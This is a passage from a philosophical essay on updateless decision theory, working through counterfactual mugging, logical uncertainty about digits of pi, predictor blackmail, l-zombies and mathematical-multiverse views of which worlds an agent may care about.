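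A comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests a practical reason for keeping the old weights: an agent who does so can learn things without losing coordination with its "counterfactual other selves". Ordinary agents sometimes have reason to avoid information, because they would respond to it in ways their earlier selves would regret. Keeping the old weights is an advantage in the symmetric game, where both selves give something up and the real one is repaid. In the original game, only the self who is asked for $100 gives anything up, and if the other self doesn't exist, Anna isn't coordinating with anybody.

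Commitment can also justify paying. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that Anna should bind herself before the toss if she can. Nesov describes a contract under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused Omega's request. Once she had signed it, paying $100 would be better than losing $1,000. Signing would also have been sensible, because heads was still possible then. Neither decision would require unconditional concern for anything.

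### Commitments that nobody made

Anna had no chance to sign a contract in Nesov's story. A recent proposal, which its author calls commitment theory, tries to do without a contract. In some situations, it would clearly have been good to commit in advance. A person can therefore make one general commitment now, before any such situation arises, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. She then has a reason to pay Omega that doesn't involve other worlds, much as someone who resolved last night to get up early has a reason to get out of bed.

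The proposal keeps nearly all of updateless decision theory's advice but applies it to what kind of agent to become rather than to individual acts. An updateless theorist tells Anna that paying is rational, whereas a commitment theorist can admit that paying is irrational when considered by itself and still say that Anna was rational to make herself into someone who would pay.

This works well in a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds Anna dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. At the cash machine, she would rather keep the money. But she is alive because she is someone who pays, and it isn't strange to say that by paying she is sticking to the plan that saved her.

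The mugging differs from this case because Anna gets nothing from being a payer. If she made the general commitment last year, she can say it was a good gamble that she happened to lose, as a soldier might say about enlisting. If she never made it, she has no promise to keep. She can only ask what she *would* have promised if she had thought about it, and people don't usually consider themselves bound by contracts they would have signed but didn't.

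In Newcomb's problem, a player who never committed in advance can act as if he had, and he will usually find that the oracle predicted this and that he is rich. By contrast, if Anna acts as if she had made no commitment, she finds that she had made none and keeps her $100.

The proposal adapts a harder test case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. Anna, alone in the universe, must open one of two transparent boxes. Opening the right-hand box will spray glitter over her house, which will take hours to clean. Long ago, a predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected her to open the right-hand one, and otherwise put nothing in it. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. Anna sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

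Before she looked, Anna would have done best to commit to the left-hand box, since a risk of one in a trillion trillion is far smaller than the risks people take to avoid a few hours' work. Keeping the general commitment therefore means opening the box with the bomb and burning to death. The commitment theorist can describe this as loyalty to her earlier self and admit that it might be more than a human being could manage. That makes the choice easier to understand, but it gives Anna little reason to die for a policy that can no longer benefit her.

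The proposal's author doesn't think the new description ultimately succeeds, because anyone who tries to justify these choices will face metaphysical questions again. This seems right about people who never made the commitment. But the proposal shows that those who did can pay without believing in the heads outcome or caring about it unconditionally.

### An unknown digit of pi

So far, the lost outcome has been one that could have happened. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega tells Anna that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks her for $100 because it is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid for an even one. Anna did not know the digit beforehand and would have given each case a probability of 1/2, so being someone who pays was again worth $4,950 on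 average.

Pi has the same digits in every quantum branch, in every distant region of space and in every one of Lewis's possible worlds. Once Anna has done the calculation, she knows that the odd case is impossible and that the woman with the $10,000 can't exist anywhere. If Anna pays for that woman's sake, the weight she gives the woman can't be a belief that she exists.

Nesov suggests that one way to get a possible alternative is to treat Omega's choice of digit as the chance event. Omega might have asked about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. A world where it did so is possible, and Anna can reason about it as she would about a coin that landed heads. But this helps only if Omega could easily have picked another digit. If it was always going to use the 10,000th, the alternative is still impossible.

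Some people take such cases to show that a decision theory should start from what an agent cares about rather than from what exists. Suppose that "caring" about a situation means being willing to pay a penny today, whatever the facts turn out to be, to prevent one's family from dying in it. Anna hasn't calculated a remote digit of pi. She would pay a penny to save her family if the digit is even, and another to save them if it is odd, so she cares about both cases even though she knows one is impossible. If she had to decide before calculating the digit, she would not want a theory that ignored either case. On this argument, existence is a poor input for a decision theory because she can't tell which case is real.

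The argument proves less than it seems to. Anna pays both pennies because she doesn't know which case is real, and this is ordinary uncertainty. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) compares it to a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a sum. Not knowing the answer and not knowing what is in the safe feel the same, and it makes sense to insure against both in the same way. The woman who took a taxi home because she might have crashed did something similar.

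To test for unconditional concern, we should offer Anna the choice again after she has calculated the digit and knows it is 8. She can pay a penny to have her family saved if the digit is odd. Nearly everybody would keep the penny. If she does too, she had a credence of 1/2 before, and calling that credence "care" adds nothing.

One technical reason not to call it a credence is that the usual laws of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including each digit of pi. One participant in the same discussion concludes that a probability of 1/2 for a digit can't be consistent. Another replies that it is consistent with what the person has worked out so far. Nobody has worked out everything that follows from the axioms, so the reply is the better guide for actual people, though it means the standard theory of probability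 needs some repair.

### Keeping the weights after the calculation

A *logically updateless* agent keeps the weights it held before a calculation even after finishing it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* explains why someone might build one. A designer who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi gives odd and even equal chances, so she will want her program to pay Omega whether the digit is odd or even. By the time Omega arrives, the program may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. To carry out her wishes, it must still care what happens to its copies in impossible worlds. The post calls the weights this requires "logical degrees of caring" and treats the conclusion as startling.

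*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) treats this as a problem of consistency. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should pay Omega, while a "smart" one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. These answers conflict if the stupid agent designs the smart one, because it will design one that pays.

This argument supports commitment without needing an impossible world. The designer has conditional concern for both cases because she doesn't know which is real, and the program does what she made it to do. The argument works only if the designer is uncertain. A commenter on the 2012 post observes that if Omega's "coin" were something like 1 ≠ 1, nobody would have agreed to pay, because everybody would have known the answer from the start. How much an agent should pay for the sake of an impossibility then depends on how good its designer was at arithmetic,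 and it is strange for a basic principle of rationality to depend on that.

The workshop's solution is meant to produce an agent that pays Omega but still works out the digit when someone offers it a plain bet. The agent has weights over several mathematical theories, some of which may contradict themselves, such as ordinary arithmetic with the added claim that the billionth digit of pi is odd. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, so the agent can't just check what follows from it. Instead it samples proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and looks at what they imply about the results of its choices. It also chooses which program to run next rather than which answer to give, so that it can run the calculation when knowing the digit would help. The notes mention "Tegmark level 5" as a possible name for the collection of inconsistent theories, one level beyond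 Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists.

Other methods of handling mathematical uncertainty don't produce this behaviour by themselves. A *logical inductor* is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent of this kind that can take 5 or 10 units and knows the value of a bit that a more powerful predictor does not know. When the bit has one value, the agent's large reward depends on the predictor expecting it to take the 5 when the bit has the other value. In that second case, the agent needs to give up 5 units for the sake of a case it knows is not actual. The piece calls this obstacle "No Updatelessness for Computations".

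Another commenter on the 2012 post thinks that Anna should pay for the coin but not for the digit. When she sees the coin land, she learns where she is among the possible worlds, but the set of possible worlds stays the same. When she works out a digit, she may learn what those worlds are like, or whether some of them are possible. An agent who keeps her old weights after a calculation is relying on a mistaken list of possible worlds. This seems to be the most natural limit on updatelessness, because the agent can still give weight to every possible world and none to impossible ones.

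Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, also sees a difference here. He says that ignoring observations fits very well with Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist, and with modal realism, because on either view the outcomes that the agent keeps weighing exist. He finds it unclear what metaphysics would make sense of logical updatelessness. A follower of Lewis who pays after the coin toss believes that the world she is paying for exists, but if she pays for the outcome in which a digit is odd and it turns out to be even, her theory implies that there is no such world.

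### What Omega would have to predict

Omega also has a problem in this version, because its offer depends on what Anna would do if a false statement of arithmetic were true. With a coin, Omega can run a copy of her mind, tell the copy that the coin landed tails, and see whether the copy pays. This involves no contradiction, because the coin could have landed tails.

Suppose instead that the digit is odd, so Omega has to find out whether Anna would have paid if it were even. If Omega runs her mind unaltered, she will calculate that the digit is odd. Nesov points out that she could then cheat by adopting the rule "pay only if the digit is odd". Omega would see her pay and give her the $10,000, but if the digit were even, she would keep her $100. To prevent this, Omega has to replace the part of her program that computes whether the digit is odd with the answer "no" and run the rest. The edited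 program doesn't pay, so she gets nothing.

One commenter replaces "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "0" and asks whether Anna should still pay when Omega's offer depends on what she would do if 0 were odd. The commenter argues that such questions have no objective answer, and that Omega's result will depend on how it is programmed. Nesov replies that the two cases differ only in degree. A digit of pi enters Anna's thinking through a single calculation, which Omega can find and change. The evenness of 0 is involved in so much else that changing it would be much harder, but he thinks the same idea applies.

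Martín Soto argues that the difficulty arises even for the digit of pi. If Omega tells the simulated Anna that the digit is even, she can check it in her head, find that it is odd, and realise that Omega has lied, perhaps because she is in a simulation. To stop her from noticing, Omega must also falsify her calculation. But she might calculate the digit in several ways, or catch the mistake through other arithmetic, and Soto sees no principled way to pick out which part of a mind's activity counts as calculating that digit. The answer may be obvious for a short program with a clearly labelled step, but that doesn't tell Omega which part of a human brain's activity to alter.

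A participant in the 2012 discussion suggests that Omega should compare the shortest proof that "if the digit is even, Anna pays" with the shortest proof that "if the digit is even, Anna refuses", and predict whichever has the shorter proof. Another participant objects that this penalises Anna when the digit is easy to calculate. There would then be a very short proof that the digit isn't even, and since anything follows from a false assumption, both statements would have short proofs whether or not she would pay.

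If Anna doesn't check the digit, these difficulties disappear, since Omega can tell the copy that it is even. If she does check it, she could treat her result as one more observation that might be wrong, an idea developed in a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. When Anna calculates that the digit is even, either it is even, or it is odd and she is the edited copy whose working Omega has altered. She can't tell which, so she should act as if she didn't know the digit, and pay. She no longer gives any weight to an impossible world, because the digits of pi are the same in both cases and only her calculation might have gone wrong. But she has to doubt both her calculation and whether she is the Anna whom Omega is asking for money or a copy that it is running to predict her.

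## An agent that cannot tell whether it exists

In the last case, Anna had to wonder whether she was the woman Omega was asking for money or a copy it was running to predict her. A blackmailer who threatens only people who would give in can raise a similar doubt without any copy.

Omega knows an embarrassing secret of Anna's and says it will publish it unless she pays $100. Publication would cost her $1,000. Making threats costs Omega a little, so it threatens only people it expects to pay, and its predictions are right 99% of the time.

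| Anna's policy | Omega predicts correctly (99%) | Omega predicts wrongly (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if threatened | No threat, loses $0 | Threat, loses $1,000 | $10 |
| Pay if threatened | Threat, loses $100 | No threat, loses $0 | $99 |

Before Omega makes its prediction, Anna would rather be someone who refuses to pay. Once Omega has threatened her, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100. A causal reasoner pays, and so does an evidential reasoner who has updated on the threat.

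The advantage of refusing depends on Omega's accuracy. If it is right with probability a, a refuser loses $1,000 × (1 − a) on average and a payer loses $100 × a, so refusing is the better policy only when a is above 10/11, or about 91%. Against a predictor that is right 60% of the time, Anna should plan to refuse only if publication would cost her less than $150.

In the coin game, Omega asked Anna for money after tails whatever her policy was. Here, her policy helps determine whether Omega threatens her at all. If her policy is to refuse, the conversation she is now having would normally never have happened.

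Most people on both sides agree that Anna should commit in advance to refusing, if she can. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, uses this agreement to introduce the general commitment described earlier. But if Omega blackmails an AI as soon as it is built, the AI has had no time to commit to anything.

### Three claims that would justify refusing

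In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied argues that nobody can justify the new AI's refusal without making a claim about what is real. The paper's main target is functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. As *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, followers of the theory ask what would happen if A or B were the right choice according to the theory, rather than what would happen if they chose A or B. They often defend it by pointing out that refusers end up richer. Schmied accepts this as a reason to become a refuser in advance, but thinks it gives little help to an agent that Omega has already threatened.

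Schmied finds three claims that would help:

- *Other branches are real.* Anna's refusal protects versions of her elsewhere.
- *Refusing makes the present situation impossible.* There is only one reality, and by refusing, Anna makes it the case that Omega never threatened her.
- *Anna may be an abstract computation.* She is the decision procedure itself, and its result determines whether Omega threatens the physical Anna.

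If Omega predicts people by running conscious simulations of them, Anna might be in one. Schmied sets this aside because functional decision theorists also recommend refusing some predictors that use much cruder methods.

A commenter on the post objects to the wording of the claim about branches, because nobody threatens Anna in the safe branches and so she can't remove a threat there. According to the commenter, her refusal makes those branches exist more and her own branch exist less. This turns existence into a quantity, a reality weight, that depends on a choice made after the prediction. The commenter compares this to how people's decisions settle the future in a deterministic world. A causal reasoner will answer that decisions settle the future by causing it, but Anna's refusal causes nothing in a branch where Omega has already left her alone.

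The claim about impossibility seems stronger than Anna needs. Omega is wrong 1% of the time, so a refuser who receives a threat can conclude that she is one of its mistakes. Another commenter makes this point and adds that she should stick to her policy because it was the better one overall. That explains how she came to be threatened, but not why she should now lose an extra $900.

The same commenter compares Anna's policy with a strategy in game theory, which specifies a move at every point in the game, including points that the strategy prevents the players from reaching. But backward induction, a standard way to choose those moves, starts with the last decision and selects the move that is best for the player who faces it, which means that Anna pays. Schmied replies that agents ordinarily imagine acts they could make real by choosing them, whereas a threatened Anna has to imagine that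 her own situation never arose.

The remaining claim has the most support among the people who developed functional decision theory. Schmied quotes Scott Garrabrant as saying that the theory's central idea is identifying with one's algorithm rather than with a physical object. In a discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, one participant denies that the two differ, since algorithms can simulate everything physical. Even if they can, this shows only that a computation could reproduce Anna. Someone who accepts this can still think that Anna is the particular woman Omega has threatened, not the pattern she shares with Omega's prediction.

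### Caring without the claim

In a footnote, Schmied considers a fourth justification, that Anna could care about the outcome without a threat while making no claim about whether it is real. Schmied rejects this, arguing that people don't care about something unless they believe, at a gut level, that it is real in some way.

This is plausible as a description of people. Once Anna knows that a digit of pi is even, she won't spend a penny to save her family in the case where it is odd. But a fact about human motives doesn't show that an agent with other motives would be making a mistake. The words "in some way" also make the claim hard to test. Whenever somebody gives up money for an outcome she calls unreal, Schmied can say that she doesn't believe it is unreal at a gut level. If she still gave up the money after seeing conclusive evidence that the safe outcome exists nowhere, the simpler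 explanation would be that she cares about it anyway.

A commenter describes an AI of this kind, which has ordinary beliefs about the world but judges an act by whether it belongs to the strategy with the best results overall. Schmied asks in what sense refusing is the best strategy for an AI that is about to suffer for it. The commenter replies that the AI calls things real if it expects to see them or can interact with them. When it works out what would have happened under another strategy, it is modelling the reasoning of Omega, who certainly exists.

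This reply shows that the AI can do the calculation without believing in other worlds. It doesn't explain why the result should still matter to the AI once Omega has finished reasoning and made the threat. The AI must also value following the best strategy, even when this costs it $900 and benefits nobody. That value is strange but involves no false belief, so Schmied has not ruled out the fourth justification.

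In a comment on Schmied's post, Wei Dai recalls that when he first presented updateless decision theory, he described the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He had suggested taking the collection of all such structures as the default setting for decision theory, because we can't rule out that they all exist physically, or that we have direct preferences about them whether or not they exist physically.

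Dai agrees that the presentation of functional decision theory played down this side of the subject, and says he doesn't remember noticing this when he was asked to review a draft of the main paper. He knows of no strong argument for preferring functional decision theory to his own theory. He thinks it is better known mainly because it was published in an academic paper and because Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers it. Schmied quotes an earlier remark in which Dai suggested that philosophers might have taken more interest if supporters had presented this work as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

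### Minds that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein gives a different reason to refuse, which is that Anna may not be entitled to assume that the threat is happening. In philosophy, a *zombie* is a creature that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Fallenstein's *l-zombie*, or logical zombie (*SUDT*, 2014), is a computation that nobody ever runs, but that would produce a person's thoughts and words if somebody did, including "I think, therefore I am". The definition also requires the computation to be unconscious.

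Suppose Omega never threatened Anna, because it worked out, without running her mind, that she would refuse. The Anna who faces a threat is then an l-zombie. The computation that describes her still contains the inference "I observe a threat, so there is a threat", but its conclusion is false. An Anna whom Omega had threatened would make the same inference and be right, so Anna can't use it to tell which of the two she is. The l-zombie's answer still has real effects, because Omega decides what to do by working out that answer.

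In a small universe, nobody ever runs most possible human minds, so if Anna gave up this inference altogether, she would have to conclude that she is almost certainly an l-zombie. Fallenstein is unwilling to accept this. If everyone infers that they exist, everyone who consciously reaches that conclusion is right. L-zombies reach it falsely, but their mistakes usually affect nobody.

Predictors are the exception, because they let an l-zombie's mistake affect real people. Fallenstein therefore separates belief from choice. Anna should believe that Omega has threatened her, but she should choose as if she had not learned this. Fallenstein also separates feelings from choice. Suppose the best policy would save humanity in nearly every case but doom it in the case a person sees. Fallenstein thinks she should follow the policy and be sad, because she is conscious only if humanity is about to die.

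L-zombies also support updatelessness in a case that commitment seems unable to cover. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years before Anna was born, and would have made the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everybody has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit to paying for the sake of the green-sky outcome. Fallenstein once concluded that we shouldn't pay. He later changed his mind, because if the sky had been green, people who had grown up under a blue one would have been l-zombies, and Omega could still have acted on what they would do. A commenter thinks commitment can cover this case, because someone who knows that the sky is blue could commit to paying before she learns what Omega has made depend on it.

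In another example from *SUDT*, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has one chance in 1,000 of landing heads. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks all of them to name a side. If it lands tails, Omega asks one of them, chosen at random. Humanity survives if everyone Omega asks names the side that came up.

A person whom Omega asks should be about 99.9% confident that the coin landed heads, because after tails Omega would almost certainly have asked someone else. Yet humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance if everyone would say "heads" and a 999 in 1,000 chance if everyone would say "tails". Fallenstein says the person should answer "tails". If the coin landed tails and Omega asked someone else, the version of this person that hears the question is an l-zombie, but its answer still matches that of the person Omega did ask.

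A comment on a similar example suggests dividing responsibility for the decision among the people who make it, which doesn't require l-zombies. After heads, each of the million people has only a millionth of the responsibility. Multiplying odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads by one millionth gives odds of 1,000 to 1 against, so a person who updates can also answer "tails". This doesn't work in the blackmail case, because Anna decides alone.

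### Whether Anna can doubt her own experience

Some defenders of refusal say that even a crude prediction contains part of Anna. If she decides by a simple rule, Omega has worked through that rule in its own reasoning. If she *is* the rule, she may be in Omega's head rather than in her living room.

Schmied objects that Anna has a full sensory experience of being blackmailed, whereas a simple rule in Omega's head has none. To think that she might be the rule, she would have to doubt that her experience is happening. This doubt is more radical than ordinary scepticism, which concerns whether our experiences are accurate. She would also have to treat the experience as giving her no information, because any updating on it would push her towards paying. Schmied says that this view "rejects Descartes" and that nobody really holds it.

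A person who feels something has no reason to doubt it merely because an unconscious process could also report a feeling. One reply to Descartes is that a mind uses a process to check whether it is having experiences, and something could replace that process with one that always answers "yes". That answer could be false, but Descartes was not relying on an answer. If nobody feels anything when the false "yes" appears, nobody is deceived.

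A better reply from the same commenter is that Anna doesn't need the doubt. She can be as certain as anybody that she is having an experience and still ignore this when she evaluates policies. Fallenstein's separation of belief from choice has the same result. This approach avoids the absurdity, but it brings back the question of why she should act to benefit a woman she is certain was never spared the threat. She would need to have made a commitment or to care about the safe outcome without believing it is real.

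Schmied's own solution comes in the last part of *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes both posts. In this solution, Anna is certain of her experience but not of which mind is having it. In a large enough universe, matter could by chance form a mind that has exactly Anna's present experience for a moment and then falls apart. She can't completely rule out that she is such a mind, in a world where the Anna on Earth has received no threat. Omega's prediction matches her choice in that world too, so she can spare the Anna on Earth by refusing.

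This makes Anna uncertain, in the ordinary way, about which world she is in. It also requires her to be generous, because a mind that lasts a moment gains nothing from the money it saves. It doesn't settle how much weight she should give the other worlds. With the figures above, refusing is better only if the worlds where Omega predicts correctly have more than ten times the weight of those where it doesn't. Schmied admits that someone who gives very little weight to the worlds without a threat will pay.

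### Updating when a choice affects who is there

Fallenstein also argues that updating fails by its own standards when an agent's choices affect whether it exists. Fallenstein says that to update, the agent needs a function m(w, π), which measures the degree to which somebody in world w consciously experiences the agent's present observation if the agent follows policy π. The function is 0 if nobody has the experience and 1 if somebody does, and anyone who believes in degrees of reality could use values in between. It is an existence tag for the observer, separate from any tag on the world.

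If p(w) is the probability of a world before the observation, its probability afterwards is

P(w | π) = p(w) × m(w, π) / Σ_v p(v) × m(v, π)

where the sum in the denominator covers all worlds. The agent then picks the policy with the highest value of Σ_w P(w | π) × u(w, π). An updateless agent leaves m out and picks the highest value of Σ_w p(w) × u(w, π).

In Fallenstein's example, adapted here with milder stakes and definite numbers, Omega wakes Anna in the year 2100 and gives her a button that will hurt her if she presses it. Omega explains that it would have given her the button in two cases. In one, humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press. In the other, humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. The two fates were equally likely beforehand. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 1,000 units, avoiding the pain is worth 1, and Omega is again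 right 99% of the time.

| World | p | If Anna's policy is to press | If Anna's policy is not to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, Omega right | 0.495 | Button (m = 1), value 999 | No button (m = 0), value 1,000 |
| Humanity survives, Omega wrong | 0.005 | No button (m = 0), value 1,000 | Button (m = 1), value 1,000 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega right | 0.495 | No button (m = 0), value 0 | Button (m = 1), value 0 |
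| Humanity dies out, Omega wrong | 0.005 | Button (m = 1), value −1 | No button (m = 0), value 0 |

If Anna does not update, pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500, so she does not press the button. If she updates, she counts only the worlds where she has the button. Under the policy of pressing, those worlds have a total probability of 0.5, and humanity survives in 99% of them, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989. Under the policy of not pressing, humanity survives in only 1% of the worlds where she has the button, so not pressing is worth 10. She therefore presses the button and hurts herself, as though this could save humanity.

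One commenter thinks pressing is right if taking one box in Newcomb's problem is right. Another answers by asking which policy Anna would have wanted to adopt beforehand. A policy of taking one box makes the player rich, but a policy of pressing doesn't affect whether humanity survives. It only changes which of the two fates Anna wakes up to when she has the button.

The example is a good objection to Fallenstein's updating agent, but it doesn't refute updating in general. In the formula, the probability of survival depends on the policy Anna is considering, which is how an evidential reasoner thinks. A causal reasoner who wakes up with the button has some fixed credence that humanity survived, and pressing only subtracts 1, so she can update and still leave the button alone. She will also pay the blackmailer, so Fallenstein needs a different argument against her.

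### Updating as indifference

Fallenstein considers another account, on which updating is a change in what the agent cares about. The agent keeps its old probabilities but gives a value of zero to every world in which nobody has its present observation. It then maximises

Σ_w p(w) × m(w, π) × u(w, π)

This is the earlier calculation without the denominator. If m doesn't depend on the policy, the denominator is the same for every policy, so leaving it out can't change which policy ranks highest. Then an agent who has ruled out a world makes the same choices as one who still thinks it possible but has stopped caring about it.

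The two accounts also agree about the button, because the denominator happens to be 0.5 for both policies. Pressing is worth 494.5 and not pressing is worth 5. They disagree about the blackmail case, because Omega threatens a payer with probability 0.99 and a refuser with probability 0.01. An updating Anna compares a loss of $100 with a loss of $1,000, so she pays. An indifferent Anna weights each loss by the probability of being threatened. She compares 0.99 × $100 = $99 with 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, so she refuses.

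That answer depends on giving Anna's life a value of zero when Omega leaves her alone. If she values an undisturbed life at $2,000, paying is worth 0.99 × $1,900 = $1,881 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, so she pays. She switches from refusing to paying once she values an undisturbed life at more than about $91. In ordinary decision theory, adding the same amount to every outcome never changes what an agent should do. It does here because Anna gives her life no value unless Omega threatens her, which makes a threat look like a benefit.

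Fallenstein raises this objection with the example of an agent that must decide whether to bring itself into existence, and will do so if the resulting world has a value above zero. The agent needs to know how good a world without it is compared with the others, and the usual idea of updating does not tell it this. Fallenstein grants that someone could have such values, but such a person would not care at all about a woman who was exactly like her until five seconds ago and then received no threat.

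A comment under *SUDT* describes a less extreme kind of selfishness, in which a person wants a good future only if she will be there to enjoy it, and sees people like her in other possible worlds as other people. Fallenstein answers that a decision theory should take an agent's values as given, so this person should act on hers. He adds that when he imagines being an l-zombie who could influence the real world, he finds that he would still care about it. This supports an unreal agent's concern for a real world, whereas Anna, if she takes the threat to be real, would need a real agent's concern for an unreal world.

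Dai suggests that an agent's concern could lie between these extremes. It might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer without being wholly indifferent to them. If k is its concern for those worlds, the value of a policy becomes

Σ_w p(w) × [m(w, π) + k × (1 − m(w, π))] × u(w, π)

An updateless agent has k = 1 and an indifferent one has k = 0. If Anna values an undisturbed life at $2,000, paying is worth 1,881 + 20k and refusing is worth 10 + 1,980k, so she refuses only if k is above about 0.955. In Dai's own example, a version of the coin game, Omega offers $101 against a payment of $100. A fully updateless agent would still pay, but someone who cared even slightly less about the other outcome would refuse.

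Dai also suggests splitting an agent's values in two, so that its concern for others stays updateless while its concern for itself changes with what it observes. He suggests this because updateless agents can't be selfish in the way people are. If somebody copies an updateless agent, both copies care equally about the first copy, whereas each copy of a typical selfish person would care more about itself. Dai is not sure that updateless decision theory handles Omega's coin correctly, and won't be until he understands whether that kind of selfishness is a mistake.

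### Existence as a matter of preference

All these formulas treat the value of m as given, as if there were a fact about which observers exist. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubts there is any deep fact of this kind. He would be mildly surprised to discover a metaphysically significant "reality fluid", because everyone in a universe without it would have the same evidence for it that we have. He thinks what the physical world looks like is probably a matter of preference, perhaps combined with which parts of reality we can reach.

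On this view, it isn't clear why an agent's physical existence should matter to its decision, unless the agent cares about existing. If it does, Christiano sees a conflict of values between the two versions of the agent in Omega's coin game, which they could settle by bargaining. Bargaining would be harder in the blackmail case, because the Anna whom Omega leaves alone would like the threatened Anna to refuse but can't give her anything in return.

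One critic replies that people's different preferences can't make reality several different things at once. The critic accepts only a weaker claim, that someone who doesn't care about other universes can ignore them when making decisions. Another participant points out that, whatever he valued, he would die if he stopped reasoning about the physical world, but not if he stopped reasoning about other worlds. Christiano could count this as a fact about which world is accessible. But an l-zombie's description contains the same dangers and deaths, so Anna can't use this fact to prove that her world is the real one.

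Christiano's argument from evidence resembles Lewis's argument that people in other worlds would have the same grounds as we do for calling themselves actual. It gives us a reason to doubt that we could detect a reality weight. To conclude that our preferences determine the weight, we also have to assume that there is no undetectable fact about what it is. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes Christiano as saying he isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether we don't exist and a real world is thinking about us.

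He thinks these questions probably don't affect what we ought to do, and suggests that people who can comfortably avoid them may do well to. Anna can't avoid them if she wants to help people who really exist. To act on that preference, she has to know who really exists, but on Christiano's view the answer depends on her preferences.

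## Worlds that are only mathematical structures

It is still unclear what it would take for the prisoner's world to exist. On one view, it already does. The physicist Max Tegmark assumes that there is a physical reality completely independent of human beings. A full description of it would then contain no human concepts, only abstract objects and their relations, so he concludes that our world is a *mathematical structure*, a set of objects with relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition. Nothing further would set our world apart from other structures, and he holds that all of them exist physically. Tegmark calls this *mathematical multiverse* Level IV because he places it above three levels from current physics, which include the distant regions of an infinite universe and the branches of a quantum measurement.

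If Tegmark is right, the existence tag is 1 for every structure, so the prisoner's world exists as long as its description is consistent. Lewis also believed in every possible world, but he thought of worlds as concrete things, unlike numbers, and Tegmark doesn't make that distinction.

Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, finds Tegmark's hypothesis "devoid of content". If being real adds nothing to a structure's description, it is hard to say what Tegmark asserts that his critics deny. But Anna's question doesn't depend on settling this, because someone who thinks the hypothesis is empty or false can still ask whether they may care about what happens in a structure that doesn't physically exist.

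### A program that cares about other programs

In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory, the decision maker is a computer program, S. Its input is a string of data containing its memories and everything it senses, and its output is its decision. On Dai's account, this decision affects every program that runs S on the same data, because each continues from the output S returns. It also affects programs that contain no copy of S but use a routine that always returns the same output as S, or always returns the first bit of that output.

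Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program with S inside it. Anna's wish to keep her $10 becomes a preference about how that program runs, and her wish to spare the prisoner becomes a preference about how a different program runs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule for a later version of the theory. For each policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

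Here E is a possible history of the programs the agent cares about, U(E) is how good E is, and M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks E is if the agent follows f. The sum has no term for whether anybody runs the programs.

The agent doesn't need to update either. If a program never gives S the present data and doesn't depend on S's answer in any other way, it runs the same whatever S decides, so S can leave it out of the comparison. Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to check that this gives sensible results. Someone draws the balls one by one, and S earns a score for stating good odds on each. The rule with the best average score across all orders of drawing gives red a chance of 1/2 on the first draw, and 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red. An agent that updates would give the same odds.

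Dai gives two reasons for applying the theory to all mathematical structures by default, and they involve different kinds of concern. The first is that all the structures might exist physically. An agent that includes them for this reason has ordinary uncertainty about what exists, and its concern is conditional on their existence. The second is that an agent might have direct preferences about the structures, which would make its concern unconditional. Dai doesn't argue that anyone has such preferences, only that a general theory shouldn't exclude them.

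### Settling a fact that cannot change

Mathematical facts don't change, so it seems nobody can affect them. Dai answers that an agent can "optimize" only the parts of mathematics that logically depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

Suppose nobody runs the program that describes the prisoner's world. Whether the machine in that world spares him is still as fixed as a digit of pi. But the machine follows Anna's decision procedure, sparing him if it returns "pay" and letting him suffer if it returns "refuse". Calculating pi involves no step that depends on Anna, so her decision has no bearing on its digits. She can't switch the prisoner's fate from one outcome to another, but she can settle it in the way that a deterministic program settles what its exact copy will do.

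Vladimir Nesov, who devised the problem of Omega's coin, claimed in a discussion with other LessWrong readers that an agent can care about and control mathematical structures that have nothing to do with the real world. These structures don't have to contain the agent in any form or even include time. He thinks the notion of control is used in decision theory only to present the consequences of possible decisions so that the agent can rank them.

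His opponent replied that whether he has an even number of eyes open is a function of him, but he wouldn't normally say he controls it, because it is abstract. If a lamp lit up whenever the number was even, he would say he controls the lamp. Infinitely many abstract functions depend on any person, and he saw no reason to care what values they take. Another participant observed that whether his eyes are open is itself a fairly abstract fact about the underlying physics.

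I think Nesov is right about control and his opponent has a good point about concern. The even number depends on the man's eyes whether or not there is a lamp. The lamp gives people something to see, and so perhaps a reason to care. Similarly, the prisoner's fate in the mathematical structure depends on Anna's decision, but that doesn't explain why his fate should matter.

### What the weights could be

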